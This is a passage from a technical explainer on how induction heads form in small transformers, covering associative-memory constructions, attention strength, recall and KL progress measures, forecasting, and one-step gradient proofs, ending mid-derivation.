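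The output memory also depends on the remapping. Even if attention reached position 12, a plain copy of "a" there would be indistinguishable from a current token, so the head would predict "a" as strongly as "b".

Freezing $\Phi_1$ at random values is optional, since an ordinary transformer can learn a matrix that serves the same purpose. Muşat and colleagues trained every weight of a two-layer transformer without feed-forward layers on lists of items and labels, using 32 tokens and 32 positions. They multiplied the learned matrices by the learned embeddings to score every possible pair of vectors. In the first layer, the large scores linked each position to the one before it. In the second, they linked each token to its copy in the separate set of directions that the first head writes to. The final matrix mapped each token retrieved by the second head to the prediction of that token. The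 construction uses the same three sets of pairs.

### How strong the memories must be

The trace assumed that attention goes entirely to the best position. With every pair stored at weight 1, it does not. If one position has score $m$ and the other $n - 1$ have score 0, the softmax gives the first a share of

$$\frac{e^m}{e^m + n - 1}.$$

| Score of the right position | 16 positions | 256 positions | 100,000 positions |
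|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 1.1% | 0.003% |
| 5 | 91% | 37% | 0.15% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 99% | 18% |

At 256 positions, uniform attention would already give each one 0.4%, so a score of 1 hardly improves on having no memory at all.

The weakness compounds over the two layers. In the example, position 12 in the literal first layer gives only 20% of its attention to position 11 and 7% to each of the other eleven positions. The trace of "a" at position 12 therefore has a length of about 0.2 instead of 1. Every later position also holds a fainter trace of "a", because its average includes position 11. The second layer at position 16 then gives position 12 a score of 0.2 and the other positions scores between 0 and 0.11, so the "b" gets 7.3% of the attention, compared with 6.25% if attention were uniform. The output memory adds up the attention that each character receives, which is 18% for "e"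 over its three occurrences and 7% for the single "b". The literal construction therefore comes close to counting the characters so far, and it predicts "e".

Multiplying the matrices by a constant fixes this, as Bietti and colleagues note for the two attention memories. When both are multiplied by 10, position 16 puts over 99.9% of its attention on position 12. The output memory also needs a multiplier, because at weight 1 the correct character ranks first but still gets a low probability. Wang and Sato use a separate multiplier for each of the three memories. In a trained model, gradient descent has to bring the matrices to the required size instead.

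No fixed multiplier is enough for every length. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that if attention scores stay within fixed bounds, the weight on every single position must shrink in proportion to $1/n$ as the text grows. To keep a share $c$ on one position, its lead over the others has to be

$$m = \log \frac{c\,(n-1)}{1-c},$$

which grows with the logarithm of the length, as *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) also points out. A share of 99% takes a lead of 10.1 at 256 positions and 16.1 at 100,000. Logarithmic growth is slow, but a model with fixed weights cannot increase its scores when it meets a longer text.

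Scaling also multiplies the noise from embeddings that are only nearly orthogonal, so it cannot help when a wrong position outscores the correct one. This noise is larger here than for single vectors, because after the first layer each position holds four vectors, and each overlaps slightly with every stored pair. With all 65 characters in the matching memory and $d = 128$, the scores of wrong positions have a spread of about 0.35 around zero, even if the first layer works perfectly. The largest of 255 such scores is typically about 1, as high as the correct score. At $d = 1{,}024$, the spread is 0.09 and the largest wrong score is about 0.26.

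Bietti and colleagues assume that $d$ is large enough to avoid this problem. But the 128-dimensional models they trained on the copying task alone reached near-perfect accuracy, so those models' matrices can't be exact multiples of the equal-weight sums. Presumably training also gives small weights to unintended pairs, and these weights cancel part of the noise.

### Fixed and random triggers

The set $Q$ in the matching memory depends on how the task chooses its triggers. If "a" and "t" are the triggers in every sequence, the memory needs two pairs. If the triggers change from sequence to sequence, any character may be a trigger, so $Q$ has to include all 65 characters.

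The attention maps of the ordinary two-layer transformer are consistent with this. With fixed triggers in training, its second-layer head responded only to those triggers, while with random triggers it responded to any repeated character, even in a sequence whose only trigger was "L". Bietti and colleagues take the selectivity in the fixed case as a sign that the attention layer itself stores the triggers, since a general copying rule would respond to any repeat.

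A smaller $Q$ produces less noise because it requires fewer stored pairs. With three triggers instead of 65, the spread of the wrong scores at $d = 128$ falls from 0.35 to 0.18, and the largest of the 255 wrong scores is about 0.5, well below the correct score. The equal-weight construction can therefore work at this size for fixed triggers, but would often fail for random ones.

A full matching memory matches any character that has occurred before, whether or not it is a trigger, so the head also retrieves characters that the model should not copy. In the example, the "h" at position 7 matches the "h" at position 2, and the head retrieves "e", which happens to be right. The "e" at position 8 matches the "e" at position 3, which came before a space, so the head retrieves a space although the next character is "r".

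### Where the construction fails

The first "a" in a sequence has no earlier copy to match, so no position holds $\Phi_1 w_E(a)$ and all the second-layer scores are zero. Softmax weights always sum to one, so these equal scores make the head attend equally to every position. The output memory then turns the average into a score for each character proportional to its count so far.

This average adds little loss at a first occurrence, because the output is drawn at random and no model could predict it. For the "a" at position 11, the best possible loss is $\log 65 = 4.17$. With the output memory multiplied by 10 and "a" left out of the bigram memory, the construction's expected loss is 4.32. The average does more harm with fixed triggers, because the head has nothing to match at any ordinary character and the average distorts bigram predictions that would otherwise be correct.

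Trained models can avoid this if the sequence contains a token that is harmless to attend to. Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, trained a one-layer transformer on a related task, also built from Shakespeare bigrams. Its fixed triggers are "t", "e" and the space, and the character after a trigger is a copy of the one just before it. Every sequence opens with a special start token. At triggers, the trained head attended to the preceding character. At all other characters, it put much of its attention on the start token, whose value vector had become very small, so the head added almost nothing to the stream. A token that absorbs attention in this way is called an attention sink.

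When Guo and colleagues replaced the softmax with a function that allows all the weights to be zero, the sink disappeared. This supports the view that the head needs a sink only because its weights must sum to one. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that a sink is necessary for a task where the model must output the average of the earlier tokens at a trigger and zero everywhere else. Bietti and colleagues use sequences with no start token, and their construction has no sink.

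The first position causes a separate failure because it has no predecessor. The first-layer head there can attend only to that position, so the stream holds both $w_E(z_1)$ and $\Phi_1 w_E(z_1)$, as if the token had followed a copy of itself. In a sequence that begins "abe ma", the matching memory at the second "a" correctly matches $\Phi_1 w_E(a)$ at position 2, but also matches it at position 1. Attention splits evenly, and the head predicts "a" as strongly as "b". Wang and Sato include this case in their formula for the copying score. If the trigger opens the sequence and its output has followed it $f$ times, the output gets a share of $f/(f+1)$ and the trigger gets the rest, so the error shrinks as the pair recurs. No choice of $W_K^1$ can prevent this error, since a softmax over a single position always gives that position all the weight.

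The model never copies the token after a trigger that is missing from $Q$, however often the trigger recurs. If the matching memory holds only "a" and "t", and every "m" in a new text is followed by "k", the query $w_E(m)$ retrieves nothing and the model must use the bigram statistics instead.

Random triggers exclude no character by design, but training can still leave some pairs weak. Bietti and colleagues found that the trained matching memory stored capital letters less strongly than lowercase ones, which appear more often in the text and so are chosen more often as triggers. Because the softmax uses an exponential, a modest weakness has a large effect. At 256 positions, a pair with a score of 5 instead of 10 gets 37% of the attention instead of 99%.

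The previous-token memory has gaps of the same kind. It holds one pair for each position up to $T$, so in a longer sequence the tokens beyond $T$ would receive no clean trace of their predecessors. Wang and Sato get around this by replacing the positional embeddings with vectors $r_{-i}$ that stand for "$i$ steps back", which the first layer adds to its keys. Their version of the memory is

$$W_K^1 = \sum_{k \in Q} w_E(k)\, r_{-1}^\top,$$

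which pairs each token with the position one step back, wherever in the sequence the token stands. It has no last position, but it now depends on the tokens, and a character without a stored pair no longer attends to its predecessor.

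## Scoring what each matrix has stored during training

The construction lists the pairs that each matrix should hold. To measure how many of them a matrix has stored at a given point in training, Bietti and colleagues use a recall score, the share of intended pairs for which the correct partner gets the highest score:

$$R(W) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}|} \sum_{(i,j) \in \mathcal{M}} \mathbb{1}\Big\{ \arg\max_{j'} \; v_{j'}^\top W u_i = j \Big\}.$$

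$\mathcal{M}$ is the list of intended pairs, $u_i$ is the input vector of a pair, and $v_j$ is its partner.

Suppose an output memory handles only four characters and has the made-up scores below after training. Each row is a retrieved character and each column is a candidate prediction, so the scores for correct predictions are on the diagonal.

| Retrieved | "a" | "b" | "e" | "s" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
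| "a" | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| "b" | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| "e" | 0.1 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| "s" | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The rows for "a", "b" and "e" have their largest score on the diagonal. In the row for "s", the wrong character "e" scores 0.6, higher than the 0.5 on the diagonal. Three of the four pairs are correct, so the recall score is 0.75.

A row counts as a success only if the correct character has the highest score in it, regardless of the margin. A softmax gives the correct character 94% in the row for "e" and 27% in the row for "b", and both rows count as successes. The row for "s" counts as a failure even though its correct character gets 28%, because another character gets more.

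### What the tests cover

| Matrix | Input vector | Candidates | Correct partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token memory $W_K^1$ | $p_{t-1}$ | positional embeddings | $p_t$ |
| Matching memory $W_K^2$ | $W_O^1 W_V^1 w_E(k)$ | token embeddings | $w_E(k)$ |
| Output memory $W_O^2$ | $W_V^2 w_E(k)$ | output embeddings | $w_U(k)$ |

These tests score each matrix without running text through the model, so an untrained matrix elsewhere cannot lower the score. A random matrix would give the right partner about once in 65 tries for tokens and once in 255 for positions. Bietti and colleagues also score $W_K^1$ separately on positions before 64.

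For the two attention memories, the formula takes a key and finds the query that gives it the highest score. An attention head's softmax does the reverse and compares the keys for a single query. The recall score can therefore differ from the fraction of queries that attend most to their correct key. If the rows of the made-up table were keys and the columns queries, the recall score would still be 0.75, but every query would attend most to its correct key, because each column has its maximum on the diagonal. The two measures agree when each diagonal entry is the largest in both its row and its column.

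The bigram memory needs another measure, because several characters can follow an "h" and none of them is the single correct partner. Bietti and colleagues compute the prediction from $W_F$ alone, $\hat p_F(j \mid k)$, which is the softmax of the scores $w_U(j)^\top W_F\, w_E(k)$. They then average its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the true bigram probabilities over all characters:

$$d_{\mathrm{KL}}(W_F, \pi_b) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat p_F(\cdot \mid k),\, \pi_b(\cdot \mid k)\big).$$

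The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical, so lower is better. If two characters each follow "x" half the time, a prediction of 60% and 40% gives a divergence of 0.02, and a prediction of 90% and 10% gives 0.51. These figures weight the errors by the true probabilities. The order in the formula usually means weighting them by the predicted probabilities, but a softmax never outputs exactly zero, so any pair of characters that never occurs in Shakespeare would then make the divergence infinite.

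The average weights every character equally, however rare it is. A poor prediction after "Z" therefore raises the measure as much as one after "e", although it adds far less to the training loss.

### Progress before the predictions improve

A progress measure tracks a quantity inside a network during ordinary training. It is most useful when it changes before the behaviour does. Copying needs all three memories, so one of them can be complete while accuracy is still near chance. In the appendix to Bietti and colleagues' paper, a single gradient step stores the right pairs in $W_O^2$, but the predictions remain almost random because the attention is still uniform. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, credits earlier work by Barak and colleagues and by Nanda and colleagues with establishing that networks can make such hidden progress.

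The circuit can fail even when all three memories have perfect recall scores. With exactly orthogonal embeddings, the literal construction scores 1 on each memory, but its attention is too weak for copying.

Researchers can compute the scores only if they know the circuit, the pairs each matrix should hold and the embeddings that represent them. A network that solved the task another way could have low scores even if its predictions were excellent. Muşat and colleagues reduced this risk by tracking 19 numbers during training, each for one possible kind of link, including links that copying does not need. Three grew larger than the rest, and the corresponding links together form an induction head. When training could change only those three numbers, the circuit emerged in much the same way, and slightly faster.

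Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, used a measure that needs no list of pairs or embeddings. They saved copies of a two-layer transformer during training, replaced one attention pattern in each copy with a perfect one, and recorded the loss. The loss fell sooner when the model had only copying left to learn than when it also had to learn matching. They stress that such measures are correlational, since a quantity can rise without anything else depending on it. They prefer clamping, which fixes part of the circuit throughout training.

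### Strong pairs and weak pairs

Bietti and colleagues also plotted every score in each trained matrix as a grid, with the intended pairs on the diagonal. They used a model trained with three random triggers per sequence and uniformly drawn outputs. The diagonal stands out in all three grids, but more clearly in some places than in others.

In $W_K^1$ the entries for late positions are weaker. According to Bietti and colleagues, this is because triggers usually first appear early in a sequence and the second layer needs only one clean trace of the trigger. If we treat positions as independent, a character that makes up 5% of the text has appeared by position 64 in about 96% of sequences. Pairs for later positions therefore receive little training signal. In $W_K^2$ the weak entries belong to rare triggers, mostly capital letters. The diagonal entries of $W_O^2$ are nearly equal, as expected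 when every character is equally likely to be an output.

The recall score doesn't reflect these differences as long as the correct partner still ranks first. It can also understate how useful a matrix is. A previous-token memory that was correct only for positions before 64 would score about 0.24, although it would cover the first appearance of most triggers. The 26 lowercase letters are 40% of the vocabulary, so a matching memory that stored only those letters would score 0.4, although it would handle most of the triggers that occur.

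With fixed triggers, the test of $W_K^2$ is easier because it covers only the triggers. If there is just one trigger, the score can only be 0 or 1. So when a curve rises sooner with fixed triggers than with random ones, that is partly because the test covers fewer tokens.

### When the scores worsen

When all four matrices train together, the scores for $W_O^2$ and $W_F$ improve at first, then worsen slightly late in training, while the model still predicts well. Bietti and colleagues tentatively suggest that the target pairs used for scoring are no longer the right ones. The feed-forward layer receives both the current token and the output of the second-layer head. When triggers are random, it may learn to use both to help decide whether to copy.

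The equations of the model show how this could lower the scores without harming the predictions. If the head retrieves "b", its contribution to the score of character $j$ is

$$w_U(j)^\top (I + W_F)\, W_O^2\, W_V^2\, w_E(b).$$

The recall score tests $W_O^2$ without the factor $I + W_F$. Suppose $W_O^2$ mapped "b" to a vector other than $w_U(b)$, and $W_F$ then mapped that vector to $w_U(b)$. The model would predict "b" correctly, but the recall score would count the pair as missing. The KL measure has a similar weakness. If the head already copies "e" after a repeated "h", $W_F$ can give "e" less than its Shakespeare probability and the total can still be right.

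A falling score therefore shows that a matrix has moved away from its assumed target, but the model may not have forgotten anything. Computing the recall score for the product $(I + W_F)\,W_O^2$ would help to show whether it has. If that score held steady while the score for $W_O^2$ fell, $W_F$ would now be doing part of the recall that $W_O^2$ did before.

### Scores based on attention

In ordinary language models, researchers can rarely list the target pairs in advance, so they usually score attention patterns. Olsson and colleagues test heads on a random sequence of tokens that repeats. A head's prefix-matching score is the average attention from a repeated token to the token that followed its earlier occurrence. For a sequence of length $n$ that appears twice,

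$$\mathrm{PM} = \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \alpha_{n+i,\; i+1}.$$

*Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) uses this formula with $n = 1{,}000$. *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* (2026) uses it with $n = 50$ and averages over 40 sequences. Because the tokens are random, a head can't score well by attending to words that would plausibly come next.

Prefix matching measures the strength of attention, which the recall score omits, and can be computed without knowing the embeddings. But it cannot separate the two attention memories. A second-layer head needs the trace that the first layer leaves, so its prefix-matching score would stay low without that trace even if its matching memory were complete. In public checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open language models, Howe found that attention to the previous token had reached 0.37 after 1.07 billion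 training tokens, when the best prefix-matching score was still 0.019. At the next checkpoint the prefix-matching score was 0.93. Because of the second layer's dependence on the first, these scores do not show that the first layer learns before the second.

The choice of test text also affects a head's score. A second-layer head trained on the fixed triggers "a" and "t" responds to only two of the 65 characters, so it would score close to zero on random sequences. Yet the head copies well on those two triggers, and its matching memory could have a recall score of 1 on them.

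Prefix matching also doesn't measure what the head writes. Olsson and colleagues therefore require an induction head to raise the score of the token it attends to, and in models with more than 16 layers they found a few heads that matched prefixes well but lowered that score. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) reports that, across heads, attention-based scores correlate with causal measures of copying, so they are still a reasonable first filter. But in *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), a probe based on prefix matching alone was worse than one that also covered the head's output at finding the training examples that promote copying.

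Attention scores can also fall without a loss of ability. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) found that induction scores in Pythia models rose sharply and then levelled off or declined slightly, while accuracy on tasks with a few worked examples in the prompt kept improving. Scores may also fall because different heads take over. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) compared the heads that first formed the circuit with those that made it up at the end of training, in three models with about a billion parameters. Of all the heads in either group, only about a third were in both. Sometimes the ability does decline. Howe reads a late fall from 0.93 to 0.36 in the Pythia model with 70 million parameters as a partial loss of copying.

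### Forecasting when copying appears

Howe tested whether an internal score can predict when copying will begin in a particular training run. The main experiment used 30 two-layer transformers trained with identical settings but different random seeds. The forecast began when a first-layer head gave at least 10% of its attention to the previous token. Howe counted copying as present once repetition improved predictions by 2 nats, roughly a sevenfold rise in the probability of the correct token.

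The runs passed the attention threshold in almost the same order as they began to copy, with a rank correlation of 0.977. They passed it a median of 975 steps before copying began, about 15% of the run. A threshold on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning, so it detected the change as it happened. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) predicts the onset from settings such as batch size and context length, so it gives the same prediction for all 30 runs.

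The attention score gave false alarms when the previous token was useful for another reason. Howe built a language in which the next token depended partly on the previous one and trained ten models that could not learn to copy, yet all ten passed the threshold. Also requiring an early improvement in copying behaviour removed the false alarms. The warning time varied with the training settings, more than doubling when the learning rate or the batch size was halved. It was steadier as a proportion of the time until copying began. Across 80 runs, the alarm typically came about 84% of the way to that point. All the forecasts concern small models and a single ability.

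Measures computed from the weights do not necessarily reveal a head's role before its behaviour does. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (Li, 2026) examined how strongly each head's key-query weights distinguish earlier positions from later ones. In trained Pythia models, this measure identifies the previous-token heads well. During training, however, the distinction appeared in the weights together with the behaviour, and before then the measure could not identify which head would become a previous-token head.

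*Patterning* (2026) chose which training tokens to reweight using susceptibility, a measure of how a component of the network responds to small changes in the data. Suppressing the chosen tokens almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming, and giving them more weight made the heads form sooner and score higher on prefix matching.

None of these tests used the recall score. A rising score for $W_O^2$ might give an earlier warning than attention does, because the model learns that matrix first, but it would probably also cause false alarms, since a one-layer model can learn to turn context tokens into predictions without copying reliably.

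## The output memory is written while attention is still uniform

In a trained model, the second-layer head attends to one earlier position, and the output memory $W_O^2$ turns the token there into a prediction. For example, it maps a retrieved "b" to the prediction "b". $W_O^2$ is the first of the three copying memories to form, even though attention is almost uniform at the start of training. At that stage the head averages the whole context, so in a sequence of 256 characters, a single "b" makes up only 1/256 of the input to $W_O^2$. Bietti and colleagues found that $W_O^2$ learns the right pairs even when both attention matrices stay frozen at their random starting values.

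### What an average of the context reveals

Averaging loses the order of the tokens but preserves how often each one occurs, and these counts depend on the answer. When a trigger appears again, its output has already followed it at least once, so if the answer is "b", the context must contain a "b". Other characters are no more likely to appear than usual.

With 65 equally common characters, each one occurs about 3.9 times on average in 256 positions. In sequences where the answer is "b", "b" occurs about 4.9 times on average, and the other counts hardly change. This difference is too small to detect in a single sequence, because a character's count varies by about 2 from one sequence to the next. Over many sequences, the variation averages out and the extra "b" remains.

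The idea is older than the work on induction heads. In *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns*, Snell, Zhong and colleagues (2021) studied recurrent translation networks with an attention layer. They froze the attention at uniform weights and found that the networks still learned which input word translates to which output word, from how often the two occurred together. This knowledge also indicated where attention would later go in a normally trained network. In an English–German dataset, the input position that such a network attended to most was among the top 5% of positions by the frozen network's word knowledge in 31% of cases, against 7% by chance.

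They also removed the signal to see whether learning would fail. The task was to copy the input, and every input was a reordering of the same 40 words, so knowing which words were present did not help predict the output. In some of the 20 training runs, the model never learned to copy. When each input instead contained 40 words drawn from a set of 60, all 20 runs succeeded.

### The setting of the proof

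Bietti and colleagues prove that one gradient step can write the output memory in a simplified version of the bigram task. In their Theorem 3, this is the first of three steps that build the copying circuit one matrix at a time.

Each sequence has one trigger $q$ with output $o$. The trigger, the output and all other tokens come from uniform distributions, so there are no Shakespeare statistics to learn. The loss covers one prediction per sequence, at position $T$, where the trigger appears a second time and the answer $y$ is $o$. Later appearances would only add similar terms to the loss.

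The proof leaves out the bigram memory $W_F$. Bietti and colleagues argue that in the full task $W_F$ soon learns the global bigrams, after which most of the remaining loss comes from the triggers. The three copying matrices start at zero, so attention is exactly uniform in both layers and every token has a probability of $1/N$. Training then takes one population gradient step of size $\eta$ on $W_O^2$.

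With uniform attention, the input to $W_O^2$ at position $T$ is

$$x = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} W_V^2 \Big( w_E(z_t) + p_t + \frac{1}{t} \sum_{s=1}^{t} \Phi_1 \big(w_E(z_s) + p_s\big) \Big).$$

The inner sum is the output of the untrained first layer, which adds to each position a remapped average of all the tokens so far rather than a trace of the previous token. The residual stream at position $T$ also contributes directly to the scores, but this contribution is close to zero for large $d$, and the proof omits it.

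### One gradient step

Lemma 2 applies because the input is a sum of many vectors. Since all answers are equally common and the model starts from uniform predictions, the step gives

$$W_O^2 = \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} w_U(k)\, \big(\mathbb{E}[x \mid y = k] - \mathbb{E}[x]\big)^\top.$$

We still need to work out how the average input changes when the answer is $k$. Let $t_o$ be the position right after the first trigger, where the output first appears. The token at $t_o$ is $k$ when the answer is $k$, but over all sequences it is equally likely to be any of the $N$ tokens. The rest of the sequence has practically the same distribution in both cases, so it cancels when we subtract the overall average from the average for answer $k$. The positional embeddings cancel too. So does the trigger, because it always appears twice and its identity is almost independent of the answer.

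Only the token at $t_o$ is left, and it enters $x$ in two ways. It contributes its own embedding with weight $1/T$, and it contributes to the first-layer averages at $t_o$ and at every later position. With $\bar w_E$ for the average token embedding,

$$\mathbb{E}[x \mid y = k] - \mathbb{E}[x] = \frac{1}{T}\, W_V^2 \big(w_E(k) - \bar w_E\big) + \frac{\tau}{T}\, W_V^2 \Phi_1 \big(w_E(k) - \bar w_E\big), \qquad \tau = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=t_o}^{T} \frac{1}{t}\Big].$$

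The first term produces the pairs that the construction calls for. If the embeddings are close to orthogonal, a retrieved token $j$ now gives token $k$ the score

$$w_U(k)^\top W_O^2\, W_V^2\, w_E(j) \approx \begin{cases} \dfrac{\eta}{NT} & \text{if } k = j, \\[2mm] -\dfrac{\eta}{N^2 T} & \text{if } k \ne j. \end{cases}$$

The factor $1/N$ appears because only one example in $N$ has $k$ as its answer, and the factor $1/T$ appears because uniform attention gives position $t_o$ only $1/T$ of the weight. With $N = 65$ and $T = 256$, each correct pair gains $\eta/16{,}640$, and each wrong pair loses about $\eta/1{,}080{,}000$. These changes are tiny at ordinary step sizes, but the recall score depends only on rank. Since the matrix started at zero, every correct partner now ranks first.

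In *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025) calculated the same kind of step exactly for a one-layer transformer. In their setup, triggers and outputs come from separate sets of tokens, and the embeddings are exactly orthogonal. For a fixed sequence length and a large vocabulary, their formula also gives each correct pair a weight of about $\eta/(NT)$.

The first step also works in other tasks. In *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026) consider a model that must decide whether a string of any length contains a particular symbol, without being told which one. That symbol occurs only in strings with the answer "yes", while every other symbol occurs in strings with either answer. After one step on the output layer under uniform attention, the symbol's weight is about twice that of any other.

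### A second set of pairs

The term with $\tau$ stores pairs that the construction does not contain. They link the remapped trace of a token, $W_V^2 \Phi_1 w_E(k)$, to the prediction of that token:

$$w_U(k)^\top W_O^2\, W_V^2\, \Phi_1 w_E(k) \approx \frac{\eta\, \tau}{NT}.$$

Bietti and colleagues call these associations spurious. They arise because the untrained first layer spreads each token over all later positions. If the output token appears at $t_o$, every position $t \ge t_o$ contains a trace of it with weight $1/t$. These traces indicate the answer as well as the token itself does, so the gradient step stores them too.

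The strength of the spurious pairs relative to the intended pairs is $\tau$, which depends on where the output first appears. In a sequence of 256 tokens, the sum is 2.8 if the output is at position 16, about 0.7 at position 128 and 0.07 at position 240. Bietti and colleagues expect $t_o$ to be near the middle of the sequence, which would make $\tau$ about $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. But with uniformly drawn tokens, the first trigger is equally likely at any position before $T$. Averaging the sum over those positions gives $\tau \approx 0.98$, so the spurious pairs are almost as strong as the intended ones.

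A working first layer would not prevent this. In the model of Kawata and colleagues, each position has a separate slot that always holds the preceding token, as if the first layer were already trained. The first training step stores a second set of pairs through that slot, equally as strong as the first set. Uniform attention in the second layer is enough to produce them, because it averages over both the output token's own position and the next one, whose slot holds the output token.

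These pairs matter once attention becomes selective. In the earlier example, a head that attends to position 12 retrieves both "b" and the remapped trace of the preceding "a". The intended pair raises the score of "b", and the spurious pair raises the score of "a" by $\tau$ times as much, so at $\tau = 0.98$ the two predictions would almost tie. Remapping makes the trace of "a" different from "a" itself to prevent this confusion, but the output memory has learned to map both to "a".

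Further training can probably correct the error, since the spurious pair now raises the prediction of "a" when the answer is "b". Bietti and colleagues say only that the spurious pairs may be "cleaned up" once attention focuses on the right tokens. Their recall score can't be used to check this, because it tests $W_O^2$ only on the intended inputs $W_V^2 w_E(k)$, not on the traces.

### Why the predictions stay near chance

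After the step, $W_O^2$ would predict "b" if the head retrieved only "b". But the head still retrieves every character in the context, so each character's score is roughly proportional to its count there. Almost every character appears, since in the uniform setting any particular one is missing from only about 2% of sequences of length 256. The output is guaranteed to appear at least once, but another character often appears more times by chance.

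Because the scores are small, the predictions also stay close to uniform. Even at $\eta = 16{,}640$, which would give each correct pair a weight of 1, the output character's count adds only about 0.019 to its score on average, compared with 0.015 for any other character. Kawata and colleagues prove that if $\eta$ is at most of order 1, each predicted probability differs from $1/N$ by at most a constant times $1/(TN^2)$. *Assign and Add* (2026), which analyses how transformers learn to combine variables in arithmetic, uses the same small-score argument to replace the model's predictions with $1/N$. The later steps of Theorem 3 also rely on this approximation.

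A much larger step would make the predictions more confident but hardly more accurate. It would multiply all the scores by the same factor, and the model would then predict whichever character is most common in the context. When characters are uniformly distributed, that prediction is right about 4% of the time, compared with 1.5% for a random guess.

Training the output layer for longer helps somewhat. Han and Ghoshdastidar tried this on a version of the bigram task with 50 tokens, in which the first layer is fixed so that every position has access to its predecessor. After 2,502 steps on the output layer alone, with attention frozen near uniform, the model predicted 16% of test answers correctly. In another run, they took one large step on the output layer and one on the attention layer, and accuracy reached 100%. So the single output step had stored what the model needed for copying, and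 the only missing part was attention that could select the right position.

### How much data the step needs

The proof assumes unlimited data. In a finite sample, some wrong tokens happen to occur with a given answer more often than usual, and the step stores these chance associations too.

A rough calculation for the uniform setting shows how many examples it takes to outweigh the accidental excesses of wrong tokens. The count of a wrong token varies by about 2 between sequences. Averaging over 100 sequences with the same answer reduces this variation to 0.2, and the largest accidental excess among 64 wrong tokens is then about 0.5, well below the output's own excess of 1. With only 25 sequences per answer, the largest accidental excess is about 0.9, and the step would often store the wrong partner as the strongest.

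Bietti and colleagues measured this on the Shakespeare task with five random triggers per sequence and uniformly drawn outputs. They did not train the matrix. Instead they estimated the average inputs $\mu_k = \mathbb{E}[x \mid y = k]$ and $\mu = \mathbb{E}[x]$ from a sample and computed the recall that a single step would give:

$$R_1 = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\Big\{ k = \arg\max_{k'} \big(W_V^2\, w_E(k')\big)^\top (\mu_k - \mu) \Big\}.$$

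Each batch had 32 sequences of 256 characters, or 8,192 tokens. A few batches, or tens of thousands of tokens, were enough to extract a useful signal, and recall improved with the dimension. The inputs in this test contained only token embeddings, without positions or first-layer averages, so they were cleaner than the inputs $W_O^2$ receives in the full model.

One batch contains only 160 trigger–output pairs, about 2.5 for each possible output, so by the calculation above a handful of batches should be too few. But in the real task, an output follows every appearance of its trigger, so it usually occurs many times in its sequence. A trigger that makes up 5% of the text adds its output to about 5% of the positions, compared with 0.4% for the single occurrence guaranteed in the proof. This makes the signal more than ten times stronger, which also fits the finding that few or rare triggers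 slow the learning of this matrix.

Proofs for finite samples require far more data than this. For a fixed number of triggers and a single sequence length, Kawata and colleagues' guarantee for the output step requires a number of sequences that grows as $N^5 T^2$, up to logarithmic factors. At $N = 65$, $N^5$ alone is over a billion. This is a sufficient condition, and their small-vocabulary experiments used 8,192 sequences. For the simpler task of detecting a symbol, Han and Ghoshdastidar's proof requires only on the order of $d \log d$ examples for the first two steps, where $d$ is the number of symbols. Both proofs assume exactly orthogonal embeddings. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (2026) analyzes finite samples and overlapping embeddings together, but for the task of recalling stored facts.

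### The effect of dimension

Bietti and colleagues also trained $W_O^2$ by itself for many steps, with the loss restricted to output tokens, and varied the dimension. Its recall score rose faster in higher dimensions. At $d = 128$, a few iterations were enough with a tuned learning rate. With the same learning rate for all dimensions, the low-dimensional models fell further behind. Bietti and colleagues attribute this extra delay to the standard scaling of the random starting weights, which may not suit every dimension equally well.

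Learning this matrix alone is a convex problem, as in Lemma 1, because the averaged input $x$ does not depend on any weight being trained while attention is frozen. Gradient descent is still slow if the loss curves steeply in some directions and is almost flat in others, because the steep directions limit the step size. Bietti and colleagues suspect that higher dimensions help by making the curvature more even. This is plausible, since random vectors overlap less in higher dimensions, so an update to one pair disturbs the others less. Below 65 dimensions, the token embeddings cannot be linearly independent, so the matrix cannot set the scores for each character separately.

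## How the matching memory and the previous-token memory are written

After the first gradient step, the output memory maps a retrieved "b" to the prediction "b", but the second-layer head still retrieves an average of the whole context. The remaining two steps of Theorem 3 write the matching memory $W_K^2$ and then the previous-token memory $W_K^1$, each with one population gradient step from zero. As before, tokens are uniformly distributed, a single trigger $q$ appears for the second time at position $T$, and the model gives every token a probability of about $1/N$.

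This order is possible because even an untrained first layer leaves a faint trace of each token on the following position. $W_K^2$ can therefore learn to match a token to its trace before the first layer is trained, although only a trained first layer leaves a clean trace.

### A trace of the trigger before any previous-token head exists

With $W_K^1 = 0$, the first layer leaves a trace of strength $1/t$ at position $t$ for every token so far. In the earlier example, `whe tsher abe ma`, the first "a" is at position 11 and its "b" at position 12, so the trace of "a" at the "b" has strength 1/12, or 0.083. Positions before 11 have no trace of "a", and positions 13 to 15 have a fainter one. The average over all 16 positions is 0.032. If the head attended more to positions with a strong trace of "a", it would therefore attend more to "b" than under uniform attention.

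The two positions that hold "a" have stronger traces, 0.091 and 0.125. The gradient still depends on the "b", because only a position that holds "b" raises the score of the correct prediction, and the output memory already encodes this.

To see how, write $h_t$ for the residual stream at position $t$ after the first layer and $\bar h$ for its average over the sequence. Let $s_k(t) = w_U(k)^\top W_O^2 W_V^2\, h_t$ be the score that the output memory gives token $k$ when the head retrieves position $t$. At $W_K^2 = 0$, the gradient is

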